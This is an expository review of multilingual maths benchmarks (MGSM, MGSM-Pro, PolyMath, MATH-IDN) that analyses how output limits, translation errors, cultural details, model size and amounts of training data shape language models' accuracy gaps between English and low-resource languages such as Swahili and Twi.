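Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model can produce, partly to control costs. If a model reaches the limit before giving its final answer, the scoring program marks the problem wrong, however good the reasoning was. This can penalise languages that need more tokens to say the same thing. With one tokenizer, an average primary-school problem takes 60 tokens in English and 471 in Odia, a language of eastern India. If the solutions differed in the same proportion, a 300-token English solution would take more than 2,300 tokens in Odia. A limit of 2,000 would cut off the Odia solution but not the English one.

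These lengths come from *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), which extends PolyMath to 18 more languages and limits outputs to about 2,000 tokens. People who read a sample of the outputs found that models often reached the limit before finishing, in well-resourced languages as well as the others. How much the limit lowers a model's score depends on the language it reasons in. A model that reads Odia but reasons in English uses roughly as many tokens as it would for an English question. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned almost entirely in English on the repaired MGSM, used an average of 283 tokens for English questions and 298 for the others. On problems this easy, a 2,000-token limit would make little difference to the gap between its scores in English and in other languages.

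A token limit can also hide a gap between languages. In Hämmerl and colleagues' preliminary tests in English, Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, solved 92.8% of the easiest problems, 3.2% at the medium level and none at the two highest levels. A model that scores zero in English can't score lower in Odia, so the two highest levels would show no gap however badly it read Odia. The difficulty of the maths is probably not the whole reason for the low scores, since ChatGPT-4o-latest averaged 40.8% at the medium level in PolyMath's own tests. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that some of their scores are lower than PolyMath's because they made only one attempt per problem. The token limit seems a better explanation, because using a single attempt makes a score noisier but doesn't lower it on average.

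The set-up affected even German. In the same preliminary tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 77.6% of the easiest problems in English and 62.4% in German. Bajpai and colleagues found that this model averaged 97.0% across the ten non-English languages of the repaired MGSM, including German. Bad translations may explain a few of the missing points. Most of the rest probably came from unfinished answers or answers outside the box where Hämmerl and colleagues' program looked for them. Researchers could check for this by reporting, for each language, how many responses stopped at the length limit and how many had no readable answer.

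### Language and culture

Maths problems from different countries often use different names, foods and currencies. A pupil in Karachi, for example, is unlikely to be given a problem about selling muffins at an American farmers' market. Models may do worse on problems with unfamiliar local details, even when the problems are in English. Comparing an American problem in English with a Pakistani one in Urdu could therefore mix the effect of language with the effect of those details.

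In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, foods, places and other cultural details in 1,198 English GSM8K problems with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname. They kept the language, numbers and calculations the same. Across 14 models, accuracy fell by between 0.3%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 5.9%, for the small Llama 3.1-8B. The drops were statistically significant under McNemar's test, a paired test that looks only at problems a model solved in one version but not the other.

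Some of these drops in accuracy may come from automatic substitutions that made the stories less sensible, not only from unfamiliar culture. In one original problem, Lisa and Peter sell boxes of chocolate bars. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell boxes of *sai bhaji*, and the question asks how many are in a box. *Sai bhaji* is a dish of spinach and lentils, which nobody counts in pieces, so a Pakistani reader might find the problem odd too. Familiarity still seems to matter in at least one case. Mistral Saba, a model trained on material from the Middle East and South Asia, did better on the Pakistani problems than some larger models.

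Azime, Belay and colleagues (2026) varied both language and culture in *Bridging the Culture Gap*. They took AfriMGSM's African-language problems and replaced personal names, organisations and currencies with local ones, but left foods and animals unchanged because changing them tended to produce nonsense. Most of the models scored higher on the plain translations than on the localised versions, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell by up to 9 points. Google's Gemma was more consistent.

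When Azime and colleagues put the same local names and currencies into the English problems, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B did better with the African details than with the original ones, while Aya Expanse 32B did worse. So local names do not make problems harder for every model, and a model that does poorly with them in an African language may do well with them in English. Scores in the African languages were mostly below 30%, partly because the prompts asked for the answer without any steps.

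A faulty question can easily look like a cultural effect, as the opening example from Azime and colleagues shows. In the original, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% monthly interest and pays after three months. In the localised Swahili version, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. The model's answer changes from 106.12 to 106, which Azime and colleagues present as a failure caused by the new names. But 106.12 is correct for compound interest and 106 for simple interest, and Peter and colleagues list this problem as ambiguous. The official answer is presumably 106, since all MGSM answers are whole numbers.

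Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on translated and localised problems to make them less sensitive to the change of names. In the results they highlight, the differences between localised and translated scores range from −2.0 to 2.3 points, with no clear pattern across languages. On 250 problems, differences this small could easily be noise. They also chose a different amount of training data for each language, and other amounts sometimes reversed which version scored higher. In Amharic, for example, Llama did 0.9 points better on the localised problems after training on 1,000 examples, but 1.1 points worse after training on 10,000.

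MGSM's problems keep their American settings in both Swahili and English, so cultural details can't explain why gpt-oss-20b does so much worse in Swahili. Cultural details matter more for BanglaMATH, whose problems come from Bangladeshi schools. They also matter for judging how well a model would help a pupil in Tanzania, whose problems would probably involve shillings.

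## How large the gap is, by language, model and difficulty

On the repaired MGSM, the best models do almost as well in Swahili as in English, but Swahili is one of the easier low-resource languages for them. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the same primary-school problems in nine languages, five of them African. GPT-5 solved 96.8% of them in English, 90.7% in Swahili and 46.8% in Twi, a language of Ghana.

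### From Swahili to Twi

English, Chinese, French and Japanese are all in Joshi class 5. Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba are in class 2, and Igbo and Twi in class 1. Xu and colleagues took the problems from MGSM and AfriMGSM, leaving out two of the 250 because they contain no digits, which a later part of the experiment needed. The prompt had no solved examples and asked for reasoning steps in English, whatever the language of the question. The table shows what percentage of the original problems nine of the models solved:

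| Model | English | French | Swahili | Amharic | Igbo | Yoruba | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 90.7 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 82.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 74.6 | 46.8 |
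| gpt-oss-120b | 96.4 | 90.7 | 84.7 | 60.9 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.6 | 87.9 | 74.6 | 39.5 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 44.4 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1 | 89.5 | 78.2 | 42.7 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 5.6 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro has an accuracy gap of 0.4 points in Swahili and 20.2 in Twi. For gpt-oss-20b, the gaps are 21.0 and 72.6. Swahili is the only African language in MGSM, so results from that benchmark leave out the much larger gaps in languages such as Twi.

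The French scores look odd because models that differ by more than 70 points in Twi all score between 87.9% and 91.5% in French, and Gemini 3.0 Pro does worse in French than in Swahili. Mistranslated questions are the likely cause, since Xu and colleagues kept the wording of the existing translations. GPT-5's French score of 89.9% is very close to the 90.0% that Peter and colleagues found when they improved the answer extraction but left the French questions unchanged. A gap of about seven points in these results could therefore come entirely from errors in the test.

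Bad translations may lower the Twi scores too, but they can't explain most of GPT-5's gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 77.8% of the Twi problems, so at most about 22% are too badly translated to solve. GPT-5 failed 53.2%, so it failed at least 31% that Gemini 3.0 Pro solved from the same text. This assumes that Gemini 3.0 Pro worked from the Twi and didn't reproduce memorised answers to well-known problems. When Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems, which makes memorised answers useless, the difference between the two models was still 32 points.

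The languages that are hardest also vary by model. Gemma 3 27B scores 27 points higher in Amharic than in Yoruba, while gpt-oss-120b scores 15 points lower in Amharic. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to which languages will be hard for another.

Many recent models can write a long reasoning trace, called thinking, before they reply. Xu and colleagues turned thinking off, or used the lowest setting for the five models that don't allow this, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models still wrote out steps in their replies, but some could probably have scored higher with more thinking. In Peter and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 95.2% on the original Swahili questions, 4.5 points more than in Xu and colleagues' test, though the prompts also differed.

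Thinking may narrow the gap as well as raise scores. Wang and colleagues tested six models with and without thinking on PolyMath, which includes much harder problems. For five of the six, the Swahili score was a larger proportion of the English score with thinking. For Qwen 3 32B, that proportion rose from 65% to 89%. The benefit might be smaller in Twi if the models understand much less of the question.

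### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

MGSM-Pro mainly tests whether models can still solve familiar problems after small changes. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Xu and colleagues turned this into a template in which a program can replace "Janet", "16" and "2". The "three" and "four" stay the same because the program changes only numbers written as digits. If the ducks laid 20 eggs and Janet charged $3, the answer would be (20 − 3 − 4) × 3 = $39.

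Each template has an equation that gives the new answer, with limits on the numbers so that the story still makes sense. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the corresponding names and numbers in the translations, and native speakers checked its work. They corrected fewer than 10% of the templates in Chinese, French and Japanese, but about 70% in the African languages. They also supplied local names, such as "Zainabu" for "Carla" in Swahili.

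Xu and colleagues changed the names, the numbers or both in each problem, with and without an added sentence that is irrelevant to the answer. In Janet's problem, the added sentence is "Janet's uncle brings 41 apples to her every week." They made five versions of every problem for each of these six combinations and averaged the scores. Averaging makes the result depend less on a lucky choice of numbers, but it doesn't remove the effect of a mistranslated sentence, which appears in all five versions.

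Local names alone made little difference. For the eight models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with the highest average scores on the original problems, apart from GPT-5, they lowered the average over the nine languages by about a point or less. New numbers and an irrelevant sentence together did much more damage. The table gives the median fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for five closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, and five open ones, whose weights anyone can download:

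| Language | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| French | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Swahili | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Japanese | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| English | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Amharic | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Yoruba | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Igbo | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Twi | 13.5 | 12.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models cope better with changes in high-resource languages. That is true of Chinese compared with Twi, but the models lost slightly more accuracy in English than in Swahili. Averaged over the ten models, the Twi gap grew only from 52.5 to 55.1 points. The difference looks larger as a proportion, because the models lost more than a quarter of their correct answers in Twi and a tenth in English. Some models, such as Qwen 3 32B, which started at 5.6%, had few points to lose in Twi.

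Memorised English answers seem to explain little of the Twi gap. Changing the numbers in the problems, without adding an irrelevant sentence, lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 7.1 points in English, 7.0 in Swahili and 7.7 in Twi. If the models had remembered answers only when they saw the English wording, the new numbers would have lowered their scores more in English than in Twi, and the gap would have shrunk.

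This does not rule out memorisation. A model might recognise a famous problem in any language and recall the answer, which would raise all its scores, or recall the method, which stays the same when the numbers change. The fall in English scores does not prove that the models had memorised answers, because the new sums may be harder. The limits on the numbers ensure that the answer is sensible, but they don't keep the calculation equally easy.

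Harder arithmetic seems to be part of the reason Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96.8% to 83.1% in English when the numbers changed. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the model's mistakes, allowing more than one type per problem. Gemini made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of the English problems and 10.8% of the Twi ones, but misunderstood the language in 0.8% of the English problems and 39.2% of the Twi ones. DeepSeek V3's rate of arithmetic errors was similarly steady across languages, while its rate of language errors rose from 1.2% in English to 62.0% in Twi. GPT-5.4 found a language error in nearly every Twi problem DeepSeek got wrong, so it may have applied the label too freely. Two people per language agreed with more than 90% of GPT-5.4's classifications of Gemini's errors, but they checked only Chinese and Yoruba.

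The irrelevant sentence seems to cause more errors in Twi. Adding it to the problems with new numbers lowered the ten models' scores by another 2.4 points in English and 4.4 in Twi. A model that misinterprets part of a question may be less likely to disregard the irrelevant sentence.

### Leading models and small ones

A model's English score is a poor predictor of its score in African languages. On problems with new names, new numbers and an added irrelevant sentence, Qwen 3 32B ranked sixth of the 18 models in the high-resource languages, with 84.6%, but fourteenth in the low-resource ones, with 24.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked twelfth in the high-resource languages, with 75.4%, but third in the low-resource ones, with 65.8%. Someone using an English ranking to choose a model for pupils who speak Yoruba could easily pick the wrong one.

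The gap is often smaller in newer models. On the original Twi problems, Google's Flash models improved from 62.5% for Gemini 2.0 to 65.3% for 2.5 and 73.8% for 3.0, while their English scores rose by less than three points in total. The improvement was much larger between two of Alibaba's models, from 5.6% of the Twi problems for Qwen 3 32B to 37.5% for the newer and slightly smaller Qwen 3.5 27B. In Yoruba, the score rose from 26.6% to 74.6%.

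The number before the "B" in these names is the number of parameters in billions. Parameters are the numerical values that a model learns in training, and models with more of them are generally more capable but cost more to run. Wang and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 3 on PolyMath, all with thinking switched on, which makes it possible to compare models from the same developer and generation. Their scores are difficulty-weighted accuracies, not percentages of problems solved:

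| Qwen 3 model | English | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili | English minus Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B | 55.8 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 5.3 |
| 32B | 49.0 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 5.3 |
| 30B | 48.2 | 44.9 | 43.6 | 36.3 | 11.9 |
| 14B | 48.9 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 11.7 |
| 8B | 49.3 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| 4B | 47.3 | 37.5 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B | 30.6 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 19.6 |

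From the 4B model to the 32B model, the English score barely changes but the Swahili score rises from 24.4 to 43.7. The gap between the two scores is also smaller below 4B, but only because the smallest model is weak in English too. Its Swahili score is still about a third of its English score.

Factors other than size also matter. In Swahili, the 30B Qwen, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, scored 7.4 points lower than the 32B Qwen. A 70B Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its R1 model scored 41.8 in English but 17.3 in Swahili, a wider gap than the 4B Qwen's. R1 itself scored 47.4 in English and 45.5 in Swahili. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored slightly higher in Swahili than in English.

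Small differences on this test may be due to chance. The two best models, Qwen 3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about 40% of the 125 problems at the top level, with a margin of error of 8.6 points. Because the top level carries 8/15 of the weight, it alone gives the weighted score a margin of about 4.6 points. Qwen 3 235B's gap of 5.3 points is not much larger than that, but the 4B model's gap of 22.9 points is far too large to be due to chance.

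All these results are for older models. Wang and colleagues' scores date from before May 2025, and the most recent models in MGSM-Pro include Gemini 3.0 Pro and Qwen 3.5. Neither test includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The improvement from one generation to the next suggests newer models will have smaller gaps, but Gemini 3.0 Pro still failed more than a fifth of the Twi problems.

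### Eighteen more languages

The languages that Hämmerl and colleagues added to PolyMath range from Hindi and Turkish to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 7,000 native speakers. For each language, a native speaker with a degree in computer science or mathematics recommended a translation program and then checked its output. Nearly half of the languages had a second round of checks.

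The checkers changed fewer than 10 of the 500 problems in Hindi and Odia, but all 500 in Uzbek and Kazakh. The quality of the machine translations probably varied less than these numbers suggest. The Hindi and Odia translations came from a model trained specially for Indian languages, which may have helped, but some checkers may also have been stricter than others.

The researchers tested 27 models and compared the new languages with English, German, Russian and Spanish. The gap averaged 2.15 and ranged from 0.67 for Greek and Polish to 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic. The paper gives no unit, but the gaps appear to be in points of difficulty-weighted accuracy. They are not comparable with the gaps in MGSM-Pro, which are in percentage points of problems solved and are measured against English alone.

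A weighted gap of 2.15 points could mean that models score 2.15 points lower at all four levels, but it could also mean that they score 32 points lower on the primary-school problems, which carry little weight, and equally well on the rest. Something closer to the second is likely if the models solved almost none of the harder problems in any language. Qwen3-235B solved almost none of them in the preliminary English tests.

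The limit on output length probably also makes the gap look smaller. Translation errors may do the same. The checkers found some in the existing non-English versions of PolyMath, and any in the German, Russian or Spanish problems would lower the scores that the new languages are compared with.

Hämmerl and colleagues found that small models' results varied erratically between languages. Larger, recent models were more consistent, especially GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also among the best performers.

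### Harder problems

PolyMath's separate scores for each level give only weak evidence that the gap grows with difficulty. It might grow because harder problems leave less room for misunderstanding. At the medium level, the model with the highest average in Wang and colleagues' tests solved 76.8% of the problems in English and 76.0% in Swahili, a difference of one problem. At the top level, the model with the highest average solved 40.0% and 35.2%, a difference of six. With 125 problems at each level, a gap that is wider by five problems could easily be chance.

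Harder problems also tend to contain more formulas, which are the same in every language. This may be why some small models do surprisingly well in Xiao, Ni’mah and colleagues (2026), in *MATH-IDN*, a test in Indonesian and three of Indonesia's regional languages, Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese. It uses the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. GPT-4.1 translated them, and native speakers corrected the results. Xiao and colleagues tested seven open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The first three in the table are general-purpose models, the fourth specialises in maths, and the last three are for Southeast Asian languages:

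| Model | English | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Buginese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8% | 48.4% | 42.8% | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 56.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.8% | 62.4% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 64.6% | 61.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| SEA-LION 3.5 8B | 61.2% | 57.8% | 54.8% | 48.6% | 42.0% |
| Bakpia 1.5B | 39.8% | 30.2% | 27.4% | 26.8% | 24.0% |
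| Komodo 7B | 19.8% | 20.6% | 19.4% | 18.4% | 17.0% |

Buginese was the hardest language for every model except Llama, and the gap from English ranged from 2.8 to 21.8 points across models. Komodo had the smallest gap, but it solved fewer than one problem in five even in English. Specialising in Southeast Asian languages did not guarantee a smaller gap. SEA-LION did better than Llama in all four Indonesian languages, but it scored 19.2 points lower in Buginese than in English, while Gemma, a general-purpose model, scored 5.8 points lower.

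These gaps are much smaller than those in Twi. Llama 3.1 8B solved 39.0% of these competition problems in Buginese, while the much larger Qwen 3 32B solved 5.6% of the primary-school problems in Twi. The formulas probably help, because a model that recognises an equation and the word for "solve" may not need the rest of the sentence. Some of the vocabulary is also familiar from Indonesian. For example, the prompts in both languages call the model an *ahli matematika* (mathematics expert). Less encouragingly, the models may have seen the English problems in training and recognised them by their formulas.

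A model can score similarly in two languages without solving the same problems in both. Gemma solved 53.4% of the problems in English and at least 47.6% in each of the other languages, but only 33.4% in all five. It solved another 37.4% in some languages but not others. Llama solved 47 problems only in English and 9 only in Buginese. Some of this inconsistency may be chance, since even a small change in wording can change a model's answer.

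Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 translate the regional-language problems into English before giving them to three of the models. SEA-LION's score on the Buginese problems rose from 42.0% to 58.2%, close to the 61.2% it got on the original English. Qwen 2.5 Math's rose from 50.2% to 58.6%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from difficulty reading the question. But GPT-4.1 had also drafted the Buginese versions, so they may have been easier for it to translate back into English than problems written from scratch by a Buginese speaker.

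## Whether accuracy follows the amount of training data

Models that solve nearly every maths problem in English often fail most of the same problems in Twi, which has very little text on the web. The obvious explanation is that the models were trained on too little Twi. According to this exposure hypothesis, the more text in a language a model is trained on, the better it does at maths in that language.

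The hypothesis has several versions, depending on which training text matters. Accuracy could depend on the total amount of text in the language, since a model has to understand Swahili to follow a word problem written in it. It could depend on the amount of maths text in particular, such as worked solutions that use *mara tatu* for "three times". Or it could depend on the amount of text that links the language to English, such as translations, which might let a model apply maths it learned in English to a question in Swahili.

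### PaLM and GPT-3

To test even the simplest version of this idea, researchers need to know how much of each language was in a model's training data, and developers rarely publish this. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) found only two multilingual models with published language shares, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) notes that OpenAI also released statistics for GPT-3's dataset.

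*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, the paper that introduced MGSM, sets PaLM's language shares beside its scores. PaLM and the version of GPT-3 in the paper are now history, and neither solved even two-thirds of the English problems. The results still matter because few newer models come with published shares. The table gives accuracy in three of the paper's set-ups:

| Language | Share of PaLM's training text | PaLM, native-language steps | PaLM, English steps | PaLM, translate first | GPT-3, native-language steps |
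|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.0% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
| German | 3.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 36.0% |
| French | 3.3% | 46.4% | 51.2% | 55.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish | 2.1% | 56.8% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 40.4% |
| Russian | 0.53% | 48.4% | 55.6% | 59.6% | 28.4% |
| Chinese | 0.40% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| Japanese | 0.38% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 50.0% | 26.0% |
| Thai | 0.04% | 52.8% | 49.6% | 50.8% | 10.8% |
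| Telugu | 0.02% | 45.6% | 46.8% | 49.6% | 0.4% |
| Bengali | 0.006% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 53.2% | 6.4% |
| Swahili | 0.005% | 35.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% | 11.2% |

The seven largest shares match PaLM's own figures, which *Blessing of Multilinguality* reproduces. In those figures, English has 578 billion tokens, so the whole corpus, excluding code, has about 741 billion. Swahili's 0.005% is therefore about 37 million tokens.

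When PaLM reasoned in the language of the question, it solved an average of 47.9% of problems in the six high-resource languages other than English and 44.9% in the four languages with the smallest shares of the training data. It did better in Thai than in Japanese, which had almost ten times as much training text. The paper reports "no strong correlation" between a language's share and accuracy, and concludes that reasoning ability may not depend mainly on how much of a language is in the training data.

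### Working out the correlation

Averaging languages in two groups hides differences within each group, and leaving out English excludes the language with the largest share of the training data. An alternative is to calculate Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

English has more than 15,000 times as much text as Swahili, so on an ordinary scale the other languages would all be squeezed together near zero. Taking the logarithm of each share makes every tenfold increase count equally. If $x_i$ is the logarithm (base 10) of a language's share and $y_i$ is PaLM's accuracy in it with native-language steps, then for all eleven languages:

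$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}} = \frac{65.7}{\sqrt{17.04 \times 550.8}} \approx 0.68$$

This looks like a fairly strong relationship, but it depends heavily on two languages. Without English, $r$ falls to 0.48, and without Swahili as well it falls to 0.22. The same calculation for the other set-ups gives a different picture:

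| PaLM set-up | All eleven languages | Without English | Without English and Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-language steps | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| English steps | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Translate first | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

PaLM's accuracy followed each language's share of the training data much more closely when it reasoned in English than when it reasoned in the language of the problem, even with English and Swahili excluded. The paper's conclusion that there was no strong correlation therefore holds better for reasoning in the problem's language. Even with English reasoning, the effect was small. Among the ten languages other than English, a tenfold larger share was associated with about 3 more percentage points of accuracy.

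There are too few languages here to show whether accuracy follows the amount of training data. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.68 runs from 0.13 to 0.91, and for 0.48 it runs from −0.22 to 0.85. The second range includes both no relationship and a very strong one. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume a random sample of languages, and the researchers chose the languages for variety. Each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about 6 points, twice the difference between PaLM's two group averages.

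In the translate-first set-up, accuracy still rises with the original language's share of PaLM's training data, by about 2.4 points for each tenfold increase. PaLM receives only English in this set-up, so the amount of Thai or Swahili in its training data should make no direct difference. Google Translate may make more mistakes in languages with less text, or the human translators may have made more mistakes in those languages when they translated the test. Either could also explain part of the correlation in the other set-ups.

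Faulty test questions can also weaken the correlation between accuracy and the amount of training data. Mistranslations in MGSM's French questions probably did this by lowering PaLM's score in French, which has one of the largest shares of the model's training data.

### Similar shares, different scores

GPT-3 did far worse than PaLM in the languages with little training text. With native-language steps, GPT-3 averaged 34.7% in the six high-resource languages and 7.2% in the other four, a gap of 27.5 points. PaLM's gap was 3.0 points.

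PaLM solved 46.0% of the Bengali problems and GPT-3 only 6.4%, although PaLM's training text did not contain a much larger share of Bengali. The share was 0.006% for PaLM and, according to *All Languages Matter* (2023), under 0.01% for GPT-3. When Google Translate first put the questions into English, GPT-3 solved 41.2%, so most of its difficulty was with Bengali rather than the maths.

GPT-3's accuracy did not closely follow each language's share of its training data either. It scored slightly higher in Chinese, which made up 0.10% of the training text, than in French, which made up 1.82%. However, these shares describe the original GPT-3 dataset, and the test used a later version with further training. GPT-3 also had fewer solved examples in some languages, which probably made its gap look larger.

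The divide is even sharper in Llama 2. *LANGBRIDGE* (Yoon, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on English maths problems. The larger MetaMath, with 13 billion parameters, solved 70.4% of the MGSM problems in English and 64.4% in German, although German made up only 0.17% of Llama 2's training text. In Swahili, Bengali, Thai and Telugu, which each made up less than 0.005%, it solved between 0.8% and 11.6%.

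This could mean that a model needs a certain minimum of text in a language, beyond which more text helps only a little. But there is no single minimum share for all models, since PaLM solved 35.2% of the problems in Swahili with a share of about 0.005%. A threshold is also hard to locate in the Llama 2 data, because no language in the test has a share between 0.005% and the 0.10% of Japanese, the least common of the high-resource languages tested.

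### Maths text and translations

Researchers know very little about how much maths text models see in each language. Hämmerl and colleagues note that OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, has 14.7 billion tokens, all in English. Meta described Llama 3.1's training data as roughly half general knowledge, a quarter maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Those categories don't show how much of the maths, if any, was in Swahili.

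Yoon and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a model can solve maths problems in a language without having seen much maths in it. They attached MetaMath to the encoder of mT5, a model trained on text in many languages. The encoder turns a question into numerical representations, and a small added layer converts these into a form that MetaMath can use. The researchers trained the connection only on English data. Accuracy rose from 0.8% to 47.2% in Telugu and from 11.6% to 49.2% in Swahili.

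The new ability must have come largely from mT5's knowledge of Telugu and MetaMath's knowledge of maths. This suggests that a shortage of text overall explains the near-zero scores better than a shortage of maths text. Telugu maths text might still help, since the combined model's score of 47.2% in Telugu is well below its 66.4% in English.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, measured how much text in PaLM's training data linked other languages to English. One program labelled the language of each token to find passages containing both English and another language. A second program matched sentences within each passage that had nearly the same meaning. About 1.4% of passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. They found 6.6 million translated pairs for French but only 28,125 for Thai and 27,349 for Telugu. They did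 not study Swahili.

These counts are available for nine of the languages in MGSM. Across these nine, PaLM's accuracy using English steps has a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of the number of pairs and 0.68 with the logarithm of the language's share. With native-language steps, the correlations are 0.19 and 0.22. The two explanations therefore fit about equally well. This is unsurprising because languages with more text tend to have more translations too. Briakou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.938 between the number of passages in a language and the number containing translations.

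As with web text, which language has more training data can depend on what one counts. Briakou and colleagues found more passages in Bengali (827,000) than in Telugu (508,000), but the MGSM paper gives Telugu more than three times Bengali's share of tokens.

### More recent models

Hämmerl and colleagues' test covers more low-resource languages. They compared each language's Joshi class with its rank by maths score, using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the languages. The correlation was 0.646, with a p-value of 0.0038, so a correlation this strong would be very unlikely if class and score were unrelated. The p-value is consistent with a comparison of the 18 languages they added to PolyMath.

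This is better evidence of a relationship than PaLM's results, but it is only indirect evidence about training data, because the classes date from 2020 and don't measure what any of the 27 models was trained on. The ranking also depends on more than maths. Gemini 2.5 Flash put its answer in the required box in only about a quarter of its responses. If models follow that instruction less often in low-resource languages, the correlation partly measures how well they follow instructions.

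Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, tried to estimate each language's undisclosed share of the training data. They had each pretrained model generate 100,000 random passages without a prompt, then used a program to identify the language of each passage. This method assumes that a model generates each language roughly as often as it saw it in training. For two sizes of Llama 2, whose shares are public, the estimated and published rankings of languages had correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 (on Kendall's measure, where 1 means the same order).

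Takase and Honda applied this method to a 4B model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and estimated that Chinese made up 22.8% of the training text, almost 40 times the 0.6% for Spanish. But the family's 32B model did no better in Chinese, solving 89.6% of the MGSM problems compared with 91.6% in Spanish. The language shares in the 32B model's training text could differ somewhat from these estimates.

Comparing models gives mixed results too. Languages outside the ten most common on the web made up an estimated 7.5% of Gemma 3's training text and 1.0% of Qwen 3's. Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen 3 32B by 10 points in Swahili, as the exposure hypothesis would predict, but the two models were within 2 points of each other in Thai, Telugu and Bengali.

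The clearest evidence in these results that training data matters comes from LLM-jp, a Japanese model whose training text was an estimated 36.4% Japanese. Its 13B version solved 66.0% of the problems in Japanese and 57.2% in English, reversing the usual gap. Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text was an estimated 1.8% Japanese, solved 53.2% in Japanese and 78.8% in English. The models differ in many other ways, including their fine-tuning, so the amount of Japanese may not be the only reason.

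Takase and Honda also compared models' scores in Japanese with the computation used to train them. Scores on maths problems and general knowledge questions rose with the logarithm of total computation, regardless of the language of the training text, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. A model can plausibly learn arithmetic from English and apply it in Japanese, whereas facts about Japan may appear mainly in Japanese. Takase and Honda did not report how well the maths scores fitted the computation spent on Japanese alone, so their results don't rule out that training on Japanese text also improves maths scores.

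The relationship may be weaker in leading models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models on conversation, not maths, in 30 mostly European languages. Open models' scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the logarithm of the number of words in two large web corpora, but the two commercial models' scores had no association with it. The commercial models may need less text to learn a language, or their developers may have used text that isn't in the public corpora. GPT-5's score of 46.8% in Twi suggests that leading models still do worse in languages with much less text than these 30.

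### What else differs between languages

Languages with more text tend to have other advantages. After English, the languages with the largest shares of PaLM's data were German, French and Spanish, which are all related to English and written in the Latin alphabet. The four languages with the smallest shares are all distant from English, and Thai, Telugu and Bengali each have their own script. A correlation across these languages can't show whether the amount of text, the script or the similarity to English matters most. Script can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM scored lowest in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet.

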